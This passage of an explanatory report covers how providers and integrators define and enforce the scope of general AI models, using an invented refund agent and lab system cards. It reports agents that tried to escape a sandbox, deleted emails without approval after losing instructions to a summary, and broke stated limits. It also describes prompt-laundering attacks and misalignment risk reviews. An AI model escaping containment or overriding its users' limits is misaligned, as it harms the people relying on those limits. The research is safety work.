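DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case also did not state how long it would remain valid. The reviewers thought this a serious omission because the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which also make a product more useful, and DeepMind was presumably working to add them. They wanted the case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

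The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They also attributed the gaps to the state of the field. The document's purpose makes little difference to an integrator, who cannot tell whether their own agent is covered unless the system, environment, level of harm and period of validity are defined.

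Barrett and colleagues then tried to use the case as an integrator would. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. For twelve weeks a team of four, with two advisers, played the parts of its safety experts and its decision-maker. (The main aim was to test a method for showing whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. The conclusions about component safety cases were a by-product.)

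The trial began with a proposal to deploy Gemini 2.5 for general use across the company. The team reviewed DeepMind's case and found three obstacles. First, the claim covered Google's own deployment and assumed Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not receive with the model. Second, the harm threshold was far too high. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, one hundredth of the reviewers' figure, so the case could be correct and still not cover an accident costing $50 million. Third, nobody had resolved the objections that DeepMind's authors and the outside reviewers had each raised to the argument.

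So the team narrowed the use from general deployment to a coding agent for the product development team. It defined the system under assessment as the model together with RobotCorp's own surrounding software and permissions. The model as Google supplied it stayed outside that boundary. RobotCorp relied on it but did not itself vouch for it, and a component safety case would provide that missing assurance.

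The new claim, much more specific than DeepMind's, was that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months would be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm meant a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products containing the agent's code. The team allotted half of that probability to human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for each. The claim applied only to a specific combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changed, even from Gemini 2.5 to a version 2.6, the agent could propose code but not merge it into the product until RobotCorp had validated the new configuration.

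The team listed as an open objection that the 1 in 10,000 figure had no derivation, and most of the evidence had not yet been gathered. The numbers therefore show how a well-scoped claim can be stated, but they can't be used to judge the safety of a real coding agent.

The team could not support even the narrower claim, so the head of product development would now decide at a project review whether to pay for the controls and evidence that a later deployment decision would need, rather than whether to deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues believe that companies often reframe decisions like this, and stopping such a project is at least reversible.

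The trial was small, using one invented company and one document written for another purpose, which Barrett and Bloomfield had already criticised in their review. It is good evidence that a safety case without a clear configuration, environment and harm threshold cannot simply be reused. The team did not test whether a component case written for the purpose would do better, because it had none to try.

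### What providers would hand over

Barrett and colleagues ask providers to supply safety application conditions, a term from railway signalling for the assumptions under which a claim holds and the duties they place on the integrator. They also ask for an analysis of how the model fails, with reliability estimates, so that integrators do not have to discover the failures themselves. Finally, they ask for capability test results in a form that helps integrators decide what their safeguards must withstand. These results would be valid only for an identified configuration.

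Customers would have few conditions to check if a provider could show that its model was incapable of serious harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues expect such claims to become untenable for the most capable models. A provider could instead argue that its model is safe everywhere because it is aligned. Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does so, which leaves claims that depend on stated conditions.

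### The electric motor

McDermid and colleagues have doubts about such components, partly because of experience. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for vehicles. A car maker might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels, with either a single motor on the axle or one per wheel. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design, since the effect of a failure depends on the layout. If a motor on one wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, whereas losing a single motor on the axle would mainly slow it down.

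That makes four layouts for a device that does one thing, whereas integrators can give a general model any instructions and tools they like and use it in dozens of languages. LHP Engineering Solutions describes another category in ISO 21448, the "non-specific" element, which seems to fit a general model better. Such an element can contribute to a system in so many ways that nobody can realistically judge its importance before knowing the context. If general models belong in that category, the clause on elements out of context does not help with them, and the integrator has to start from its own application.

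On this view, a supplier does not have to analyse every possible use. The motor's maker could assume a single motor on the rear axle and make no claim about other layouts. A customer who wants a motor at each of the four wheels would then know that the analysis for that layout still has to be done. Similarly, a provider could pick one narrow use and treat its model as an element out of context for that use only. RobotCorp's team did something similar from the customer's side when it narrowed its scope from general use to a coding agent.

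This answers the objection about complexity but gives up coverage. Covering three languages, four types of input, three lengths of task and five sets of permitted actions would mean testing 180 combinations. At 1,000 tests for each, a provider would need 180,000 tests for every new model version. More likely, it would cover a few popular uses, such as customer service, and leave other integrators no better off than they are now. It would also be tempted to choose assumptions under which the model does well but which few real customers can meet. The 61508 Association's warning about best-case certificates would then apply to models too.

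### A specimen record for the refund agent

The following record applies these proposals to the invented refund agent. It draws on the safety-manual checklist, Barrett and colleagues' three requests and the gaps in DeepMind's case. All its entries and figures are invented. The record could accompany the documentation that EU law already requires providers to give integrators.

The imagined provider expects many shops to use its model for refund requests. It has built and tested a reference agent with refund rules from three sample shops.

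| Field | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Model version 7.2, fixed copy of 1 September 2026. The provider's refund instructions, revision 4, plus up to 1,000 words of the shop's own rules. Three tools in the provider's format: read an order, request a refund, send a reply. No memory between emails. |
| Languages and input types | German and English. Text emails of up to 2,000 words, including quoted messages. No attachments. |
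| Length of task | Up to eight tool calls per email. |
| Permitted actions | Read orders. Refund the full price of one order, up to 200 euros, and confirm this by email. Refuse a refund by email. Pass the email to staff. |
| Evidence and failure rate for each | 6,000 test emails; see the next table. |
| Situations tested and failed | Emails about two orders: wrong order in 45 of 300. Requests for part of the price: wrong sum in 20 of 200. |
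| Situations not tested | Other languages. Orders more than two years old. Emails written to trick the agent. |
| Assumptions of use | (A) At most 1 in 1,000 emails reaching the model is about more than one order. (B) The payments tool refuses any sum other than the order's full price, any sum above 200 euros and any second refund for the same order. (C) At most 1 email in 5 needs more than four tool calls. (D) The shop has tested the agent with its own refund rules. |
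| Changes that void the record | Any change to the model version, the provider's instructions, the permissions, or what the tools accept and return. Adding memory, a language or a type of input. |

In the 6,000 main tests, the provider counted a failure whenever the agent's final action differed from what trained staff would have done under the shop's rules. The table divides the same emails in three ways, so each group of rows adds up to 6,000 emails and 21 failures. It has no separate row for reading orders, because a misread order appears as a wrong final action.

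| Part of the scope | Test emails | Failures | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,000 | 6 | 1 in 500 |
| German | 3,000 | 15 | 1 in 200 |
| One to four tool calls | 5,000 | 8 | 1 in 600 |
| Five to eight tool calls | 1,000 | 13 | 1 in 80 |
| Agent refunds the order | 3,600 | 12 | 1 in 300 |
| Agent refuses the refund | 2,100 | 6 | 1 in 350 |
| Agent passes the email to staff | 300 | 3 | 1 in 100 |

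The rates are rounded because more digits would overstate their precision. The 61508 Association considers it misleading to quote equipment failure rates to two or three decimal places, since engineers can predict them only to within a factor of ten or so. Rates estimated from small counts are also imprecise. For example, six failures in 3,000 emails are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 230.

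For ordinary software, an IEC 61508 safety manual concentrates on the specification, interfaces and operating environment rather than failure rates. The specimen requires more because a language model can fail on one email and succeed on another that looks almost the same. A model's failure rate only makes sense with a description of the emails used to measure it.

If the retailer's 10,000 daily emails resembled the test emails, the agent would take about 35 wrong actions a day. Around 20 of these would be wrong refunds, costing at most 4,000 euros. The provider cannot know whether that is acceptable. The retailer might compare the figure with its staff's own error rate, or with the cost of checking every refund by hand.

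The provider could also have turned its untested situations into assumptions, for example by writing that no customer will try to trick the agent. The retailer can't make that true and could hardly find out whether it is. An assumption of use should be something the integrator can check or bring about. The provider should list everything else as situations not tested, so that the retailer can see that evidence is missing.

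### Checking three of the assumptions

Assumption A limits the share of emails about more than one order. The invented retailer first writes a filter that counts the order numbers in each thread and sends any thread with two or more to staff. The filter will miss a customer who writes about "the lamp and the coffee machine" without giving a number, so staff read a random sample of 3,000 old emails that the filter let through. At 20 seconds each, this takes about 17 hours. If they find no email about two orders, the retailer can be roughly 95 percent confident that the true share is below 1 in 1,000. If they find 12, the share in the sample is 4 in 1,000, or about 40 emails a day, and at the failure rate in the record the agent would pick the wrong order in six of them. The assumption then does not hold, and the retailer has to improve the filter, perhaps by looking for two product names,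 and draw a new sample.

Assumption B is about the payments tool, which is ordinary software, so the retailer can test it without the model. An engineer requests a refund for the exact price of an order, then for one cent more and one cent less. She tries orders that cost 200 euros and 200.01 euros. She requests the same refund twice, first a minute apart and then at the same moment, because a tool that checks for earlier refunds before recording the new one might pay both. A few dozen requests are enough, and the results remain valid until someone changes the tool. Assumption A is still just as important, because the tool would pay a 180-euro refund for the wrong coffee machine if it matched the full price of a real order, as it does here.

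To check assumption C, the retailer has to run the model. It runs the agent on 2,000 old emails with the payments tool disconnected and counts the tool calls. Suppose half the emails need more than four calls, because the retailer's order system stores every parcel separately and the agent has to look up each one. In the provider's tests, only a sixth of the emails needed that many. At the rates in the record, the retailer's mix of emails would lead to about 73 wrong actions a day instead of 35. The retailer could fix this by having the order tool return all the parcels at once, but what the tool returns is part of the configuration. Changing it would void the record, and the retailer would have to repeat the tests or ask the provider to do so.

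## The view that providers should test broadly and set limits by policy

The invented provider in the last example chose one use for its model and tested for that. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose general models are among the most capable available, instead test what a model can do in many fields, whether it could contribute to a catastrophe and how it tends to behave. They publish much of what they find. They also list the uses they forbid in a usage policy, and customers decide whether the model is suitable for any other use.

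### The case for testing before the use is known

The main argument for this view is that nobody can list the uses of a general model in advance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models had, by their release on 9 November 2026, designed three electronic devices that worked, settled two open questions about black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A provider that released models only for uses it had already validated would probably have excluded all of these uses.

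The most serious dangers also depend less on the application than errors such as a wrong refund do. A model that can help somebody build a biological weapon can do so through a chat assistant, a tutoring app or a badly protected refund agent. The provider can test for this once, with help from biologists and with the safeguards switched off. Five thousand integrators could not each run such tests, and if they did, they would mostly repeat each other's work. Some behavioural tendencies, such as reporting a task as finished when it isn't, would cause trouble in almost any agent. Even McDermid and colleagues, who favour starting from the application, treat tests for dangerous capabilities as the developers' job.

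Broad tests also suit the pace of releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, appeared on 1 September, ten weeks before the new ones. In that time, a provider can rerun a fixed set of tests but could not reassess thousands of customers' products.

A usage policy covers some of what the tests leave out. The provider can forbid a use without testing it, and can forbid more uses when it learns of new dangers. Anthropic also monitors use, and by default keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to do so. But a policy works mainly through contracts, and a customer may break the rules unnoticed or contest them, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Governments can also add limits. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that government directives led Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos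 models, though it later restored access to Fable.

This is a good reason to have providers test for severe risks, but a weaker reason to rely on the same tests when the hazard is a refund for the wrong order, which exists only because the retailer connected a payments tool.

### What the labs put in writing

Labs publish most of their test results in system cards, which are reports that accompany a model's release. Product pages usually give a shorter account of what the model is for.

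Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends the model for "ambitious, open-ended technical work in coding, scientific research, and finance". Anthropic suggests starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. That presumably includes reading emails about broken lamps, but the recommendation does not forbid the retailer from using Fable for it.

The page also reports Anthropic's tests of the model as an agent, in which it worked for days on loosely defined engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. The benchmark closest to the refund agent's work is AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent on it, against 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1 and 53.9 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The retailer could use these scores to decide which models to try, but they aren't an estimate of how many of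 its refunds would go wrong, because the benchmark's tasks and tools are different from its own.

Anthropic states that, unless it notes otherwise, the scores come from models run with safeguards on and at their highest effort setting. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on a task, and it makes a measurable difference to scores. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test for which Anthropic notes a specific setting, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent at "Xhigh". Gangwar reports that at "High" it only matched the 45.5 percent of Opus 5.5, at roughly half the cost. A retailer with 10,000 emails a day has a reason to choose a cheaper setting, and the headline scores would then describe a configuration it does not use.

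Other tests measure behaviour. In one, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent. This is good evidence that the newer model is less inclined to attempt an escape, but it is not an estimate of how often a customer's agent will try, because that also depends on the customer's tasks and on how many openings the customer's sandbox has.

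OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI added this when it revised the alignment section six days after publishing the card on 3 September. The revision also clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model, which matters because a model can do well on a test that resembles its training and behave worse elsewhere. An integrator still has to work out whether its own setting resembles the tested ones.

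In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to break the safeguards. When acting as an agent, it also dealt more safely with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. The invented retailer faces a different kind of fraud, in which a customer asks for a refund on a lamp that was never broken. The request looks like an ordinary complaint, so a model that reliably refuses to assist fraud may still pay the refund.

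Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the RobotCorp team tried to reuse, follows the same approach for a single severe risk.

These documents record the intended scope loosely, mostly as recommendations. Usage policies record the permitted scope. The test results count towards a validated scope, but only for the configurations the labs chose. The enforced scope appears only where a lab describes its safeguards, and safeguards are the difference between Fable and Mythos.

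### One model in two releases

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is generally available, while organisations have to apply to Anthropic for Mythos. In its system card for the previous pair, Anthropic described them as "two configurations" of one model.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
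| Who can use it | Customers generally | Organisations that Anthropic has approved, for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research |
| Requests about cybersecurity or biology | Safeguards pass many of them to a less capable model | No such safeguards |
| Score on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents | 74.6 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Score on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity test | Not on the product page | 89.6 percent |
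| Main protection against misuse | The safeguards | The choice of customers |

The safety argument is therefore different for each release. Anyone who claims that Fable is safe to sell to the public has to show that its safeguards work. For Mythos, they would have to show that Anthropic admits the right organisations and that those organisations keep control of their access. Tests of the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, would support only part of each argument.

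Some evidence carries over from one release to the other. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it found that Mythos 5 had low rates of deception and cooperation with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". That inference is reasonable for the requests Fable itself answers, but it gives little evidence about the rest, which a different model answers. In most applications, Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards send flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and its biology safeguards send them to Claude Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves.

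Suppose the invented retailer also sells garden supplies and has built its agent on Fable 5.2. A customer asks for a refund because a bottle of fungicide leaked over some mouldy seedlings. A biology safeguard might flag her email by mistake, and the fallback model, Opus 5, would then decide on the refund. If this happened to one email in 2,000, a model the retailer had never tested would handle five customers a day. The retailer could test Opus 5 as well, or send flagged emails to staff, but only if it knows that this can happen.

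Safeguards can also change while the name of the release stays the same. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic revised its biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, so Fable would answer some requests it had previously passed on. A safeguard may also fail to cover what its owner thinks it covers. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests. As a result, it raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

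A record of what somebody has validated for "Claude Fable 5.2" would have to include the model's name, the safeguards in force during the tests, the fallback models and the effort setting. An organisation that obtains adjusted safeguards through one of Anthropic's verification programmes would need a different record.

### What EU law asks providers to tell integrators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general models to give integrators at least the information listed in *Annex XII*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act. Providers must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into, and the usage policy. They must also provide the licence, the architecture, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools that integration requires, and information about the data used for training, testing and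 validation.

The list does not include test results, so under the annex an integrator can learn where the test data came from without learning how the model performed on it.

Most large providers follow a code of practice that turns the annex into a form. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The form, published in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* by Oliver and Bommasani's working group, marks whether each item is for integrators, national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor of general models.

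Two of the form's items concern scope. Under "Intended uses", a provider describes either the uses it intends or those it restricts or prohibits, in a recommended 200 words. Under the next heading, it describes either the kinds of system that suit the model or the kinds that don't, in up to 300 words. The form is looser than the law it implements, because Annex XII calls for the tasks that the model "is intended to perform". If a provider answers both items negatively, an integrator learns only part of what is permitted and doesn't learn what the model is intended to do.

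A positive answer may not help much either. The form's examples of intended uses include "customer support", and its examples of systems include "autonomous systems". A provider that entered both would place the refund agent within its model's intended scope, regardless of which languages the customers write in or what the payments tool allows.

The table below sets the form against the specimen record for the invented refund agent.

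| Field in the specimen record | Nearest item that the form gives integrators |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Model name, with a list of its public versions; required software and its version |
| Languages and input types | Types of input, such as text or images, with their maximum size |
| Length of task | None |
| Permitted actions | Usage policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system |
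| Evidence and failure rate for each | None |
| Situations tested and failed | None |
| Situations not tested | None |
| Assumptions of use | Technical means, hardware and software needed for integration |
| Changes that void the record | None, though providers have to update the form when relevant information changes |

The provider also describes the main assumptions behind the model's training to the authorities, but not to integrators. The second section of Annex XI of the Act requires providers to include evaluation results in the technical file they keep for the authorities. That section applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and Oliver and Bommasani leave it to a separate chapter of the code. The AI Office can demand the file, but a retailer has to rely on whatever the provider puts in its system card.

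The general duty behind the form covers more than the form's fields. Integrators are entitled to the information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well, as far as these matter for their own system. Under the code, an integrator can request more information if it needs it for that understanding and to meet its own duties under the Act. The provider must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional, but may still protect trade secrets.

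The invented retailer might ask how often the model picks the wrong order when a German email thread contains two order numbers. If the provider has the figure, it should probably hand it over, and 14 days is fast compared with running a test from scratch. If the provider has never tested such threads, the code's wording doesn't require it to start. An answer of "we don't know" would still be useful, because the retailer could list the case under situations not tested. But the retailer can only ask about situations it has thought of, and SOTIF engineers worry most about scenarios nobody has thought of.

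The code also has gaps in who it covers. Its documentation measures do not apply to providers that release a model under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that modifies a model may become the provider of the modified version, but its duties cover only the modification.

### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Broad testing should work best for the question it is designed to answer, which is whether a model could cause a catastrophe in any use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses this question for the models the company had in mid-July. It argues at length that the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions, was low. The previous report had rated this risk "very low".

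The argument is a chain of claims. Anthropic thinks the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about. It thinks the models are very unlikely to have severe unknown misalignment that affects all their behaviour, and it expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also claims that safeguards and monitoring would probably stop some of the harm.

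To support the third of these claims, Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the models in question, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". How far they together support "very unlikely" depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each would miss a hidden problem one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it one time in 625, but if they fail for a shared reason, such as a form of misalignment that none of Anthropic's methods can detect, the chance may be close to one in five.

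METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples they had seen that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

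The review has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither. METR made small wording changes and improved the methodology in response to Anthropic's feedback, but kept its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

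The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable release, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out. It also helps an integrator less than an argument that the model behaves well, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe can still make smaller mistakes, such as paying out for the wrong coffee machine.

Anthropic's own list of limitations bears more directly on the integrator's problem. It includes the possibility that some misalignment appears only in certain contexts and is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A context that triggers bad behaviour in an otherwise well-behaved model is much like a triggering condition in SOTIF. Every integrator's instructions, tools and records create contexts that Anthropic has not seen.

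METR also examined the report's section on automated research and development, the risk that models dangerously speed up AI research or other fields. Once models score near the maximum on a test, the test is saturated and can no longer show how much they have improved. Most of the relevant tests were already saturated by the February report, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. By August, the best of the tests built around research tasks were saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

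METR had much more access for the August report, including to non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since the February report. The new threshold may well be better, but ISO 21448 requires developers to decide on acceptable risk before testing. When a company revises a threshold between reports, outsiders have to check whether it did so before or after seeing the results.

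Experience in use can partly make up for tests that are no longer informative. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) based its confidence in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, partly on weeks of public deployment without major incidents. Unlike most test results, such evidence comes from real configurations. But it can reveal only failures that are large enough to notice, which would not include a shop's wrong refunds.

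The evidence also goes out of date quickly. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after the mid-July date the report covers. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out before the first review, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after the second.

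## The view that scope must be enforced while the agent runs

Usage policies, system cards and the specimen record put limits in writing, but a document can't stop an agent from exceeding them. The invented retailer could keep a flawless specimen record on file while its agent answered emails in Polish and refunded three-year-old orders. Some engineers therefore want technical measures that confine the running agent to the situations and actions somebody has validated, so that the enforced scope is no wider than the validated scope.

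*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the commercial reason for enforcing scope while the agent runs. A single leaked patient database or irreversible payment can severely damage a company, so the company needs to know "whether certain actions can be ruled out, even under an adversary", which a low average error rate doesn't establish.

### Written limits that agents crossed

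Most integrators put their limits in the agent's instructions. Those instructions can disappear during a long task, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and the surrounding software replaces older history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software summarised the history. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction. Repeating the restriction after the summary cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing text explains much but not all of the problem. In wider tests, ordinary summaries kept 17 percent of such restrictions, while storing them separately and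 adding them back after each summary preserved more than 90 percent.

Agents also break limits that are still in their context. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent had to retrieve a code from a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing who owned any ticket, but it could read the ticket only by reassigning it. Agents stayed within the limits in an estimated 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Stating the limits in a formal list of rules worked no better than stating them in a casual message. These figures overstate how often agents would break limits in ordinary work, because every task forced a choice between the goal and the limit.

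### Asking the model to refuse

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will refuse requests outside its clearly stated purpose. They used 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wrote instructions for 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The instructions listed what the agent should and must not do, and gave sample refusals.

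Each agent received 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 unrelated multiple-choice exam questions. It also received the same exam questions disguised by another model as requests within the agent's purpose, a technique the researchers call prompt laundering. For the invented refund agent, a laundered algebra problem might ask for the value of x "so that I can work out my refund". The researchers repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi.

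On average, the open-weight models accepted about 92 percent of the questions within their purpose but refused only about 64 percent of the unrelated ones. They did much worse on laundered questions. The table gives English results for three of the open-weight models and for three closed models that the researchers tested separately.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Unrelated questions refused | Laundered questions refused |
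|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

One mistake could make an agent more likely to make others. Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources helper, refused 99.6 percent of plainly unrelated questions, but only 53 percent after it had answered one laundered question. The same could happen to an agent that works through long email threads.

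Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. One adds a sentence after the user's question, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its instructions. The other has the model reduce the question to its shortest form before responding. The first raised Llama-3.3's refusals of laundered questions from 4.2 to 85.4 percent, and the model still accepted 98.3 percent of in-scope questions. But it cut acceptance of in-scope questions from 73.7 to 37.1 percent for Gemma-3 (27B) and from 96.7 to 56.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so an integrator would have to test the remedy again on each new model.

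The best closed models of 2025 did well on this test, but exam questions are far outside a shop's business, and answering one does little harm. The retailer's difficult cases look like ordinary work. For example, an email in Polish about a broken lamp and a thread that quotes two order numbers are both refund requests. A model's refusal in conversation is also weak evidence of what it will do with a payments tool.

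### Rules outside the model

Ordinary software can check an agent's request to a tool before the tool acts on it. Hong and colleagues call these checks symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules in code that apply whatever the model has written. The alternative is a neural guardrail, in which a second model judges the first and may itself be wrong.

One of their examples is a benchmark in which an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already departed. The instructions forbade this, but the cancellation tool did not check for it.

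Hong and colleagues examined three benchmarks, for airline bookings, an in-car assistant and medical records. Of 126 requirements on the agents' behaviour, they judged that fixed rules could enforce 93, or 74 percent. All but five of these needed only simple measures:

- checking a tool's inputs, for example that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it
- rejecting output that does not fit a fixed format
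- asking the user for confirmation through ordinary software
- showing a fixed text in place of one the model has written

The remaining five needed rules about the order of steps or where information may flow. The share of enforceable requirements ranged from 17 of 18 for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for medical records. Language models generated the medical requirements, so that part of the count is weak evidence of what a hospital would demand.

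The researchers then ran agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5, with all the requirements in their instructions. Without the rules enforced in code, agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 percent of airline tasks with GPT-5, and in up to 78 percent of medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate them. With the rules enforced, the rate was necessarily zero, because the code rejects every forbidden call. The more informative result is that the agents completed no fewer tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent on the car tasks and from 68 to 70 percent on airline bookings, though the second difference is too small to count as evidence of a gain. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the agent learns from the error message what was wrong and can try something else.

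In the specimen record, the invented payments tool already checks the sum and refuses a second refund for the same order. The retailer could add two rules:

1. Before each refund, count the different order numbers in the email thread. Pay only if there is exactly one and the refund is for that order. Otherwise send the thread to staff.
2. Before each refund, add its amount to the total paid since midnight. If the result is above 400,000 euros, stop all payments and alert a manager.

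The first rule would have stopped the 180-euro refund for the wrong coffee machine, however badly the model had misread the thread. The second limits losses from errors that nobody has thought of. If the retailer normally refunds 300,000 euros a day, the rule rarely interferes, but it cuts the agent's maximum daily payout from 2 million euros to 400,000.

"Refund goods only if they arrived damaged" cannot be written as a rule of this kind. Software can look up the price and the delivery date, but it can't tell whether the lamp was broken when the customer opened the box, or whether "it doesn't work for me" describes a defect or a change of mind. Hong and colleagues found that requirements calling for common sense were hard to express as fixed rules, as were those about tone, made-up facts and the order of a conversation. Engineers can sometimes substitute a cruder requirement, such as making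 the customer submit a photograph and tick a box marked "arrived damaged". Software can check that both are present, but not whether the customer is telling the truth.

Rules can also apply at several points. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a design in which the model sees only the tools it may use. If it requests another tool, because it made one up or followed instructions in a malicious text, the software rejects the request. Each permitted tool also has a limit on its impact, so a command-line tool can run diagnostics but not delete anything. None of these checks uses a language model.

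### Three layers and their arithmetic

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms in a care home, bring water if the residents need it and leave them alone during rest periods. Before the robot moves, software can check its plan against the caregiver's authority and the home's rules. The robot can learn only from sensor data that one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure. Nobody can know in advance that a resident will step into the corridor as the robot passes.

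Bensalem and colleagues assign these checks to three layers. Each layer has a contract like the component contracts described earlier, and its guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The last column below applies the layers to the invented refund agent. The functional layer applies most loosely, because they designed it for machines that move.

| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees | In the invented refund agent |
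|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan carries out the request and breaks no policy or ethical rule | The sender is a customer, and the plan fits the refund rules |
| Operational | The plan meets the user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only within its operational design domain and gets less autonomy as conditions worsen | The email is in German or English and concerns one order less than two years old |
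| Functional | The robot is within its domain and under the speed limit set for it | It hits nobody and uses no excessive force; any violation triggers a correction or a safe stop | Each payment matches the order's price, is no more than 200 euros and happens once |

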